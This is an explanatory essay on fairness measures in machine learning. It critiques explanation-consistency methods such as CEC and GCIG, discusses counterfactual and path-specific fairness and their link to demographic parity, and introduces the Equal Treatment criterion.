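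CEC training minimises the usual prediction loss plus two penalties, one for unequal error rates between the groups and one for the average squared CEC score. Popoola and Sheppard gave both penalties a weight of 1 and used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Computing the attributions made training about three to five times slower.

The table compares ordinary training with CEC training. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

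| Data | Average CEC score | Same prediction, different reasoning | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 → 0.208 | 68% → 17% | 0.735 → 0.693 |
| Adult | 0.478 → 0.083 | 68% → 1% | 0.907 → 0.876 |
| Mortgages | 0.360 → 0.159 | 51% → 1% | 0.998 → 0.995 |
| Synthetic | 0.293 → 0.275 | 39% → 30% | 0.992 → 0.996 |

CEC training produced the lowest average CEC score on every dataset, which is unsurprising because no other method tried to lower it. Wang and colleagues tested their training penalty more stringently, penalising local weights and then measuring SHAP values. Popoola and Sheppard also report that no other method beat CEC training on all three of accuracy, equalized odds and the CEC score, on any fold of any dataset. But they acknowledge that CEC training had an advantage here, since a method with the best result on one criterion cannot lose on all three.

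On German Credit, about 90% of people had the same prediction as their matches but different reasoning under the disparate impact remover, Hardt's method and Agarwal's method, compared with 68% under ordinary training. This increase doesn't show that the methods made the reasoning worse, because ordinary training left another 24% of people with both different reasoning and a different prediction, for a total of 92%. The average CEC scores under the three methods were between 0.54 and 0.55, slightly lower than under ordinary training. The methods mainly made matched people more likely to receive the same prediction. Popoola and Sheppard describe this shift and object that it makes the bias harder to detect, which is true, but the people concerned did at least get equal decisions.

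Some of the comparison methods also performed badly at their own task. Hardt's method is designed to equalize error rates, but on the synthetic data it left a gap of 0.60, compared with 0.05 for ordinary training. Results from such a model provide little evidence about how models with fair outcomes make decisions.

### A lender that approves nearly everyone

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that CEC training costs little accuracy, partly on the basis of the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, which is the true-positive rate:

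F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On German Credit, the F1 score barely distinguishes a useful model from a useless one. The data contain 700 good customers and 300 bad ones, so a lender that approved everybody would have a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.824. The network reached 0.826 with ordinary training and 0.815 with CEC training.

The same number appears in an experiment where the researchers added the penalties one at a time. With the CEC penalty alone, F1 was 0.8235 and the gap in error rates was exactly zero. They infer that consistent reasoning naturally leads to fairer outcomes. But approving every applicant would give exactly the same results, and it equalizes all error rates without assessing anyone's application. The researchers noticed that larger CEC penalties pushed the network towards nearly constant predictions, which may already have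 happened at this setting.

The opposite comparison in that experiment is inconclusive too. Adding only the penalty for unequal error rates barely changed the share of people with the same prediction and different reasoning, which was 71.4%, compared with 70.5% without it. But the penalty widened the gap in error rates from 0.26 to 0.35, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a model's reasoning when its outcomes become fair.

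German Credit is a poor dataset for this purpose. Popoola and Sheppard attribute the high scores to unequal treatment of women in 1990s Germany, but according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the loans date from 1973 to 1975, and nobody can recover the customers' sex from the published data. One code covers single men as well as married, separated or divorced women. Many researchers have inferred sex from this code because the original documentation was wrong.

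The mortgage results also need checking because the network's AUC of 0.998 is far higher than the 0.68 to 0.74 that *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* reports for four models on 446,902 applications from New York in 2017. An AUC of 0.998 means that the network ranked almost every pair of approved and refused applicants correctly. The years and features differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but such a large gap could mean that one of the features in the 2024 data reveals the decision. If so, the attributions would mostly describe that feature.

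### Explaining one person against two averages

Two months before CEC, the same researchers proposed Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG) in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*. GCIG explains the model's prediction for one person twice, once against each group's average, so it needs no matching. A large difference between the two scaled lists of attributions is supposed to mean that the model's reasoning depends on the group context.

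FairX, the accompanying training method, adds GCIG to the prediction loss along with a penalty for unfair outcomes. It updates the group averages gradually, since a single batch may contain few people from one group. It also treats the averages as fixed when it adjusts the network, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by shifting these reference points. Each explanation takes 8 or 16 steps along the line from the baseline, which slows training by roughly the same factor.

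The researchers tested FairX against the same six methods. It lowered the average GCIG score by between 65% and 82% compared with ordinary training:

| Data | GCIG score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

GCIG scores correlated only weakly with the gap in error rates. FairX appeared to make explanations much more stable with almost no drawback.

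However, the COMPAS result, an F1 of 0.967, is implausibly high for a prediction of rearrest. In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), an ordinary neural network on the same dataset reached an F1 of about 0.60 and an accuracy of 67%. Logistic regression also had an accuracy of 67% in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026), which used seven features: age, sex, the charge, prior offences and three counts of juvenile offences.

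FairX's version of the data has 18 features, and one of them may reveal the outcome. The public files contain two outcome variables, one for any new offence and one for violent offences, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* warns of redundant variables and data leakage. If a variable closely related to the outcome remained among the features, the network could copy it. Five of the seven methods had the same F1, 0.967, and the same gap in error rates, 0.023, as one would expect if they all relied on the same feature that predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

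A separate COMPAS experiment adds to the doubts. Ordinary training gave a GCIG score of 0.030, less than a sixth of the 0.193 in the main comparison. FairX lowered it to 0.023, a 24% improvement, compared with 82% in the main comparison. A constant difference in scale could explain the lower starting score but not the smaller percentage improvement. The written definition and the training algorithm also scale the attributions differently, so it is unclear which scaling each figure uses.

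### A model that ignores the group

Even with better data, we would not know whether a high score on either measure indicates unequal treatment. Model A is a good test of this because it ignores the group. The calculations below apply the published formulas to Model A and do not appear in either paper.

As an earlier example showed, separate group averages can produce a difference under model A when only average incomes differ. The difference is larger if the groups differ on both features. Suppose that, among people with the same true label, the average feature values are (4, 5) in group 0 and (5, 4) in group 1. An applicant with (6, 6) then has attributions of (1, 0.5) relative to group 0's average and (0.5, 1) relative to group 1's. Scaled to length 1, these become (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which are 0.63 apart.

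Model C, which does use different formulas, gives a similar figure. For an applicant with (6, 6), its two lists are 0.77 apart if both groups average (5, 5) and the group is a feature. An auditor who saw only 0.63 and 0.77 could not tell which model treated the groups differently.

Popoola and Sheppard warn in the CEC paper that group-specific baselines mix up differences between the groups' features with discriminatory reasoning. This warning applies to GCIG, but in their survey they still present GCIG as one way to enforce their general condition for fair explanations.

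For a linear score, the difference between the two lists before scaling depends only on the model's weights and the groups' averages, not on the person's own features. This difference measures how heavily the model relies on features whose averages differ between the groups. Popoola and Sheppard argue that such reliance has no legitimate predictive justification, because the averages compare people with the same label. But a feature whose average differs between groups can still help predict who will repay within each group. GCIG may help discourage the use of proxies, but a high score does not show that a model applies different logic to similar people.

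With scaling, a lender can also improve its score by using a single feature. If model A ignored years in work and used only income, the applicant with (6, 6) would get the list (1, 0) against either group's average. GCIG would be zero for this applicant, even though average incomes still differ between the groups.

### Near-identical applicants with opposite reasons

CEC avoids GCIG's problem by using the same baseline for both members of a pair. For a linear score, the baseline then cancels out of the difference between their attributions:

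φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x̃) = wⱼ × (xⱼ − bⱼ) − wⱼ × (x̃ⱼ − bⱼ) = wⱼ × (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ).

Popoola and Sheppard note that any difference that remains in a group-blind model depends on how well the two people match.

This holds for the raw attributions, but CEC scales each list to length 1 before comparing the two. Suppose the shared baseline is (5, 5), and an applicant with (5.1, 4.9) is matched with one with (4.9, 5.1). Model A gives both a score of 5 and refuses both. Their attributions are (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.05), which differ only slightly. After scaling, they become (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These are exact opposites, so the pair has a CEC score of 1, the worst possible.

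Matching applicants more closely would not help. Applicants with (5.01, 4.99) and (4.99, 5.01) also score 1, as do even closer pairs, until the attributions become so small that the formula's safeguard against dividing by zero takes effect. Two almost indistinguishable people are therefore classed as having the same prediction but different reasoning under Model A, and their score is higher than the 0.71 for Model C, which uses two different formulas.

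The score again depends on the baseline. If the baseline were (3, 3), the attributions of the first two applicants would be (1.05, 0.95) and (0.95, 1.05), and their score would be only 0.05. CEC takes the baseline from the first person's group, so if the two groups' averages were (5, 5) and (3, 3), the same pair would score 1 or 0.05, depending on which applicant the auditor started with.

*FRInGe* (2026) reviews several ways to make integrated gradients less dependent on a single baseline, including expected gradients, which average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data. This averaging does not help model A, because for a linear score the average attribution over many baselines equals the attribution from the average baseline. If that average baseline is (5, 5), the two applicants still have opposite lists.

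Comparing the lists without scaling them would work better here. The attributions of the near-identical pair under model A differ by a total of 0.2, and those of the pair with (6, 6) under model C differ by 2. But raw attributions depend on the units of the score, so multiplying every score by ten would make a model look ten times worse. An auditor could correct for this by dividing all attributions by the same number, such as the spread of scores among all applicants.

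### What matched pairs within one group would score

With many features, few people are close to average on all of them, so a score of exactly 1 for near-identical applicants should be rare. High scores more often occur because the matched individuals are not very similar. CEC has no threshold that separates this effect from unequal treatment. The synthetic data suggest how large the effect can be.

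In those data, the same rule determines the labels for both groups. Suppose that the ten financial features are independent, normally distributed and equally important, and that groups and labels are equally common. About 2,500 people then have the group and label needed for a match. By a rough calculation, the nearest is about 1.7 standard deviations away. Under a linear score that ignores the group, this distance alone produces an average CEC score of about 0.27. The network with ordinary training scored 0.293, and CEC training lowered that only to 0.275. Imperfect matching could account for nearly all of both scores, including those of the 39% of people whom the researchers classified as victims of hidden bias.

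On the real data, the matching may ignore features that matter to the decision. For German Credit, it uses seven features, but the comparison of attributions covers all 20. Suppose a group-blind lender gives equal weight to income and savings, each with an average of 5, and an auditor matches applicants only on income. Two applicants with an income of 6 might have savings of 7 and 3. Their attributions are (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the pair scores 0.89. The lender has good reason to assess these applicants differently, and the difference would be the same for two women or two men with the same figures.

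Training a network to reduce such scores discourages it from using any feature outside the approved list. In the Adult data, these features include education, which would probably help predict income. Leaving them out entirely might have a similar effect with much less computation, but none of the six comparison methods does this.

A control would show how much of the score depends on the group. For each woman, the auditor could find the most similar man with the same label, as CEC does, and also the most similar other woman with that label, using the same baseline for both comparisons. If woman-man pairs average 0.56 and woman-woman pairs 0.55, sex explains almost none of the inconsistency. If woman-woman pairs average only 0.10, the evidence of unequal treatment is much stronger.

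The earlier examples show why subtracting the within-group control works. Under model A, applicants with (5.1, 4.9) and (4.9, 5.1) score 1 whether or not they belong to the same group, so the subtraction leaves 0 and removes the false alarm. Under model C, two applicants with (6, 6) score 0 within a group and 0.71 across groups, so the subtraction leaves 0.71 and preserves the real difference between groups.

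The pairs in the control must be about as close as the pairs across groups. This is difficult when one group is much larger. In the New York mortgage data, 91% of applicants belong to the majority group, so a majority applicant usually has a closer match within that group than among the other 9%. Even a group-blind model would then give lower scores for pairs within the majority. An auditor could correct for this by searching among equal numbers of people from both groups or keeping only pairs whose distances are similar.

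Wang and colleagues' test already includes a comparison of this kind, but only for whole sets. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) offers a precedent for individuals. For each person who complains of discrimination, the method assembles a control group and a test group of similar people and tests whether the decisions they received differ by a statistically significant amount. An auditor could build the same two groups to compare attributions.

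Another option is to change only the person's protected attribute instead of finding a match, as Germino and colleagues do in their explanation difference. Popoola and Sheppard point out that this keeps legitimate differences between people out of the comparison. Model A would always score zero, whatever the baseline, because changing the group has no effect on the model. For an applicant with (6, 6), model C's SHAP values would change from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75), a total difference of 1.

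The same property prevents the explanation difference from detecting proxies. If model C selected its formula based on an applicant's browsing history instead of their sex, changing the recorded sex would not change the browsing history, the formula or any attribution. CEC could still detect the proxy by pairing a woman and a man with similar finances and different browsing histories. Detecting it without a second person would require knowing how the woman's browsing history would have differed if she had been a man.

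## Counterfactual fairness and consistent logic

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's outcome would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. It relies on a causal model, which states what affects what and by how much. One needs such a model to work out, for example, what a woman's browsing history would have been if she had been a man.

The usual tool is a structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of observable variables, such as group and income, background variables that none of the observable ones cause, and equations that compute each observable variable from its causes. A graph can show the same dependencies as arrows:

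group (s) → income ← background factor (U)

Suppose that s is 0 or 1, that income is on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, and that

income = U + 2s.

U stands for everything else that determines income, such as skill and effort, and has the same distribution in both groups. A member of group 1 earns 2 points more than a member of group 0 with the same U. The equation does not give the reason, which may be that employers favour group 1 or that its members work longer hours.

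### The definition and its three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for all features x, groups a and a′, and outcomes y,

P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means that someone sets the group to that value in the causal model. Both sides start from the same person, with features x and actual group a. Checking the condition takes three steps, shown here for a member of group 1 with an income of 6:

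1. Abduction: infer the person's background factors. Since 6 = U + 2, U is 4.
2. Action: change the group, so that s = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that follows from the group. The income becomes 4 + 0 = 4, and the model scores the person again.

The features often do not determine U exactly. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over U, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

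Ana would pass this test. If sex affects neither income nor years in work, she would still score 72 points as a man, though for different reasons. But the definition covers every applicant, and a woman with Ana's income and only six years in work would lose her loan if she were a man. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) summarises such changes in two rates: the share of refused applicants who would have been approved in the other group, and the share of approved applicants who would have been refused. For Ana and Ben's lender, both rates are 50%.

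A score that is counterfactually fair for every possible person, not just current applicants, must be the same function of the background factors U in both groups. Two people with the same U then get the same score for the same reasons, as long as the reasons are expressed in terms of U. Counterfactual fairness can still conflict with consistent logic because lenders see incomes, not U.

### Two people who both earn 6

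A lender that uses income as the score ignores the group and treats equal earners alike, so it meets every test of consistent logic. But it is not counterfactually fair, because the member of group 1 who earns 6 would have earned 4 in group 0 and therefore scored 4.

The score "income − 2s" is counterfactually fair because it equals U, so this person scores 4 in either group. But someone in group 0 who also earns 6 scores 6. With a threshold of 5, the lender would approve the applicant in group 0 and refuse this person, although both earn the same.

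The reasons differ too. Suppose the groups are equally large and U averages 4, so the average income is 5. With the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients attribute +1 to income for both people, but the attribution to group is +1 for the member of group 0 and −1 for the member of group 1. Like model B, the score therefore passes a comparison of local weights but fails a comparison of complete attributions.

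Kusner and colleagues use a similar structure to show that deleting the protected attribute can make a model unfair. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a least-squares regression on car colour and race corrects for this. Likewise, if repayment depended only on U, regressing it on income and group would give income − 2s.

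However, borrowers repay out of their actual income, so repayment probably depends on income as well. If the outcome were U + income, the best fit would be 2 × income − 2s. The member of group 1 who earns 6 would then score 10 but would have scored 8 in group 0, so the most accurate score would not be counterfactually fair.

### Predicting grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and LSAT scores, so no observed feature was safe to use directly.

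One of their fair models assumes that a hidden variable, knowledge, affects all three results, and estimates that variable for each student. The other treats earlier grades and LSAT scores as the sum of a race effect, a sex effect and an error term, and predicts from the error terms alone. A student's error term measures how far their result is above or below the model's estimate for their race and sex.

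| Basis of the prediction | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Error terms | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were about 5% and 6% larger than those of the model that used all features. This comparison understates the fair models' value if Kusner and colleagues are right that first-year grades are also biased, because it counts any departure from those grades as an error.

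The researchers then assumed the knowledge model was true, changed students' race or sex in it and recomputed their results. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model that used all features, but changing sex hardly affected them, because the estimated effects of sex were small. The model without race and sex showed a similar pattern, with smaller shifts. Kusner and colleagues defend such simulations as the normal way to assess a causal method, but a simulation based on a causal model cannot show that the model is correct.

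The error-term model also reproduces the conflict over equal earners. Two applicants with the same grades and LSAT score but different races have different error terms, so they can get different predictions.

### Measuring similarity by the background factor

The conflict disappears if two people count as similar when they have the same U. Someone in group 0 who earns 6 then counts as similar to someone in group 1 who earns 8, since both have a U of 6. The score "income − 2s" gives both of them 6, while the score "income" gives them 6 and 8. Under this similarity measure, the counterfactually fair score satisfies the condition of Dwork and colleagues, and the score "income" does not.

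Kusner and colleagues note that individual fairness and counterfactual fairness can be combined. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) develops a measure of similarity from a causal model, because ordinary distances between features don't capture similarity when a protected attribute affects those features. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) points out that the original form of individual fairness evaluates similarity in the real world.

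The reasons must also be expressed in terms of U. If the lender's features remain income and group, the attributions are (+1, +1) for the person in group 0 and (+3, −1) for the person in group 1, although both score 6. If the lender first converts income into U and uses only that, each person gets a single attribution of +2. The college that adjusted SAT results for adversity faced the same choice between correcting the data and correcting the score.

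Using U assumes that the 2 extra points of income should not help members of group 1, even though the money is real, and that U is a fair basis for the decision. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, describe background factors as things within a person's control. In the equation, however, U is everything except the effect of the group, so it can include advantages such as rich parents or good health, which a luck egalitarian would also object to.

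*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) discusses a case that makes the choice of U more attractive. Two law school applicants have the same grades, but one has a disability that halves the time available for study. That applicant's grades would have been at least as high without the disability, and the other applicant's would have been no higher with it. A counterfactually fair prediction that rises with both the actual and the hypothetical grades therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other. Matching the two on grades would ignore the fact that the disabled applicant had half as much time to study.

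Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, also raises the harder problem that the disadvantage may continue after the decision. A business owner who faces prejudice from local customers is more likely to default, so a loan granted on a counterfactually fair score could leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests first screening out extreme risks with an ordinary prediction, and spreading the cost of failure through public funds, charities or tax incentives for banks. In the income example, someone in group 0 who earns 4 gets the same fair score as someone in group 1 who earns 6, but has less money for repayments, and somebody has to bear that risk.

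### Changing the group and nothing else

A simpler test, like the explanation difference, changes only the recorded group. For the member of group 1 who earns 6, it gives the opposite verdict to the full three steps:

| Score | Change only the group | Change the group and recompute income |
|---|---|---|
| income | 6 → 6, pass | 6 → 4, fail |
| income − 2s | 4 → 6, fail | 4 → 4, pass |

Changing only the group measures its direct effect on the score. Its indirect effect runs through other features, in this case income. Moving from group 1 to group 0 raises the score "income − 2s" by 2 directly and lowers it by 2 through income, so the total effect is zero.

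*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this simpler test a counterfactual interpretation of individual fairness. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that counterfactual and individual fairness become indistinguishable if one ignores the connections between features.

*CAFP* (2026) proposes a repair that uses the same shortcut. It averages each person's scores under the two values of the protected attribute, as an approximation to fairness that needs no causal model. For the score "income − 2s", the average is income − 1, which ranks people exactly as income does, so the repair turns a counterfactually fair score into an unfair one.

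Comparing two people "who happen to coincide" on all their observed features, as Silva puts it, has the same limit. The two people who earn 6 differ in U, so comparing them does not show what would have happened to either in the other group. At most, it reveals a direct effect. Matching on fewer features can also pick up effects that run through the omitted features, but it mixes these effects with ordinary differences between the two people. The nearest-neighbour matches in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* also have this problem.

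### Fair and unfair paths

The original definition treats every effect of the protected attribute as illegitimate, as *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes. That can be too strict. For example, in the 1970s, graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. Kusner and colleagues suggest that the path from sex through choice of department to admission is acceptable if the choice is the applicant's own. A direct path from sex to admission would still be unfair.

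Path-specific counterfactual fairness formalizes this distinction. The test changes the group only along unfair paths and keeps features on fair paths at their actual values. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) credits Chiappa with developing the idea and notes that it lets institutions decide which paths are admissible.

Suppose 1 of the 2 extra points in group 1 comes from longer hours and the other from employers' favouritism. A lender that considers only the effect of hours fair should use the score income − s. The member of group 1 who earns 6 then scores 5. The same person in group 0, working the same hours, would earn 5 and also score 5. A lender that considers both paths unfair needs income − 2s, and one that considers both fair can use income.

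Two people from different groups with equal incomes would score 1 point apart in the first case, 2 points apart in the second and the same in the third. In this example, path-specific fairness therefore agrees with consistent logic on observed features if the lender treats the whole pay gap as legitimate, because accepting every path through income gives the same result as including income in the similarity measure. Choosing which features make people similar also means choosing which effects of group membership are fair.

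Path-specific tests require more causal knowledge than the original definition because they involve estimating each path's contribution separately. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) sets out a standard division into direct, indirect and spurious effects. Spurious effects reflect associations between group and outcome that group membership does not cause.

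### Whether anyone can verify the causal model

Data can rule out some causal models but not decide between all of them. Suppose that U takes the values 2, 4 and 6 equally often. Group 0 then has incomes of 2, 4 and 6, and group 1 has incomes of 4, 6 and 8. The incomes in group 1 would be the same if the true equation for that group were

income = 10 − U.

Under this equation, the people who would earn most in one group would earn least in the other. A member of group 1 who earns 8 has a U of 2 and would have earned 2 in group 0. The score "income − 2s" would fall from 6 to 2, so it would no longer be counterfactually fair.

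The reversed equation is implausible, but even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could not rule it out, because no one's income is observed in both groups. Kusner and colleagues concede that, more generally, infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even those that pass every available test remain conjectures.

The arrows in a causal graph can also be uncertain. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three standard methods for learning causal graphs to the Adult income data and got substantially different results. One method, PC, found a direct link from sex to salary and several indirect paths, including some through marital status and weekly hours. Not every graph supported a causal path from race, sex or age to salary. According to the paper, a missing path in a learned graph does not show that the social mechanism is absent.

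*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a language model to write counterfactual versions of people's records, then checks them against a causal graph estimated from the data. It describes this check as a practical proxy rather than evidence of exact causal effects.

A more cautious approach is to report a range. In the example with three incomes, someone in group 1 who earns 6 might have earned anything from 2 to 6 in group 0, so from the data alone, the counterfactual value of "income − 2s" could be anywhere between 2 and 6. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* applies this idea, known as partial identification, to fairness. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) lists other responses to the shortage of complete graphs, including guarantees that need only part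 of a graph.

Kusner and colleagues reply that their approach at least makes its assumptions explicit. This is a fair point against matching, because an auditor who matches applicants on income assumes, usually without writing it down, that the effect of group on income is acceptable. But the auditor can match applicants without knowing how the pay gap arose, whereas a wrong equation in the causal model gives the wrong counterfactual income.

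### Whether the criterion amounts to demographic parity

In the original income example, the counterfactually fair score also satisfies demographic parity, because U has the same distribution in both groups and so any threshold approves the same share of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a counterfactually fair score satisfies demographic parity. If the score depends only on background factors, and those are independent of the group, then the score is independent of the group too. For the converse, they take any score that satisfies demographic parity, declare it to be the estimate of a person's background factor, and use that estimate as the prediction. Changing the person's group doesn't change the background factor, so the prediction stays the same and is counterfactually fair.

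Silva accepts the first half for the simple case but notes that path-specific versions have no such link with parity. For instance, the score "income − s" averages 4 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. Silva rejects the second half because calling a computed number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. The score "income − 2s" satisfies demographic parity under both the original equation and the reversed one, but is counterfactually fair under only one.

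Silva's own counterexample is more general. Suppose the incomes a person would have in the two groups follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Subtracting the group's average from each income and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a score with the same distribution in both groups, whatever ρ is. The score is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, meaning that everyone would keep their relative position in the other group, but it is impossible to determine ρ from data.

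Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not necessarily imply counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem applies when one may choose the causal model after seeing the score. Allowing that choice defeats the purpose of the test, much as a lender would defeat the purpose of individual fairness by deriving the similarity measure from its own decisions. Silva has the better argument about the definition.

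Their paper's practical results are harder to dismiss. On the law school data and two other datasets, two simple methods for achieving parity did better on fairness, accuracy and speed than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness. One adjusts each score for the average and spread of its group. In the income example, it ranks people exactly as "income − 2s" does. Someone who already assumes that people would keep their relative position may therefore gain little from a more elaborate causal model.

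*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a narrower equivalence. Under a specified causal model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people who share the same value of a variable V, which the model recovers from their features and group. The counterfactual world may differ in chance events, such as whether a noisy neighbour disturbs someone's homework. The result supports Silva's view that any equivalence needs causal assumptions, and it brings counterfactual fairness closer to individual fairness, with V determining who is similar.

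### Whether race or sex can change by itself

Replacing s = 1 with s = 0 is easy in an equation, but it is less clear what the change means for a person. Many statisticians hold that only something an experimenter could in principle change counts as a cause, which seems to exclude race and sex. To get around this, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant and treating perceived race as the variable that changes, as in experiments that send employers identical applications under different names.

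In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that counterfactual tests of discrimination miss the real problem. On this account, race in the United States is a set of social relations built up over centuries, which shapes people's schooling, neighbourhoods and medical care. The idea of an otherwise identical person of another race is therefore incoherent, as is the idea of a decision-maker who sees two such people as differing in a single trait. On this view, calling an act "discrimination" both describes and condemns it. Establishing discrimination requires an account of what the racial categories mean and a moral theory of fair treatment, and a difference between two hypothetical outcomes provides neither.

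Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, which means that one mechanism can be changed without altering how the others work. They compare sex with religion. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of a separate fact of being Catholic. Similarly, the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so removing it would change the category itself.

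This argument also casts doubt on the distinction between direct and indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational, but it isn't wrong in the particular way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. Sex has social significance because of patterns in careers and choice of subject, which a causal graph would show as indirect effects. If a direct effect of sex is discriminatory because of those patterns, a method that separates direct from indirect effects loses its moral basis.

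Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, which may each be possible alone but are not possible all together. They also argue that people can call unfairness real because causal chains lead from race to outcomes. Phenomenal World (2019) suggests that path-specific methods might in theory meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge, because they follow the effects of race through other parts of a person's life. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that these methods still place race as a separate item at the top of the graph.

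Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine the predominant view that the effect of race is the effect of perceived race, which researchers commonly equate with disparate treatment.

Changing the recorded sex in a trained model's input is a clear operation. The objection applies mainly to calculating how the rest of the person's life would have differed. For example, the equation income = U + 2s assumes that the person's skill and effort would have been the same in the other group, which is doubtful if belonging to a group shapes both.

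Comparing reasons for matched people avoids that step, because both people are real. But Kohler-Hausmann's criticism extends to the choice of who counts as "similarly situated". In a 2015 case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, for example, a government expert analysed 20,059 forms filled in by sheriff's deputies. The judge found the analysis inadequate, partly because it did not control for factors such as drivers' reactions to the police. Yet how a deputy treats a driver can affect both the driver's reaction and how the deputy records it, so matching drivers on their reactions could conceal discrimination. Before comparing the reasons of a model trained on such forms, an auditor would have to decide whether to include drivers' reactions in the similarity measure.

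## Consistent logic and equal outcomes between groups

Every comparison of reasons so far has required someone to decide who counts as similar. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, propose a criterion that avoids this decision. They call it Equal Treatment, and it requires a model's attributions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute:

φ(X) ⊥ A.

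Here φ(X) is the complete list of Shapley values for a randomly chosen person, and ⊥ means that the list gives no information about the person's group. An auditor checks whether the lists of all the women have the same distribution as the lists of all the men, without matching individual women with men.

Mougan and colleagues take the idea from liberal political philosophy, particularly Robert Nozick and Milton Friedman, who held that people should receive equal treatment whatever the results. Researchers in machine learning had often interpreted this principle as demographic parity. Mougan and colleagues object that a model can approve two groups at the same rate, as demographic parity requires, and still treat them differently.

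### From equal attributions to equal outcomes

Equal Treatment implies demographic parity. A person's Shapley values add up to their score minus the average score, which is the same for everyone. If the list of values is independent of the group, then so is its sum, and therefore so is the score. The score then has the same distribution in both groups, and any common threshold approves the same share of each. Applying the argument separately to people who would repay and people who would default gives equalized odds.

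The proof requires the whole list of attributions to be independent of group membership, not just each attribution separately. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the results of two coin tosses, 0 or 1, and the score is x₁ − x₂. Group 1 consists of the people whose two results agree. Each feature equals 1 half the time in both groups, so each attribution on its own is independent of group membership. But everyone in group 1 scores 0, and everyone in group 0 scores 1 or −1.

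The converse of the theorem is false. In Mougan and colleagues' example, the score is f = x₁ + x₂. In group 0, x₁ follows a bell curve around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ is spread evenly between −3 and −1. In group 1, the two features swap roles. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Each feature averages zero overall, so its attribution equals its value. The attribution of x₁ is therefore usually positive in group 0 and always negative in group 1, which violates Equal Treatment. (The paper subtracts each group's own average instead of the overall one. This understates the difference but leads to the same conclusion.)

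This model is an odd example of unequal treatment because it adds the same two features for everybody. Ana and Ben's lender is a better example. The women and men it scores have the same incomes and careers and equally distributed scores, but their attributions differ because the lender uses two formulas.

### A classifier that guesses the group

To test for Equal Treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict people's group from their attributions. They use one part of the data to train the original model, a second to train the inspector and a third to test it. If the attributions are independent of the group, the inspector's AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. A significantly higher AUC is evidence against Equal Treatment, and the attributions that contribute most to the inspector's predictions indicate which features are responsible.

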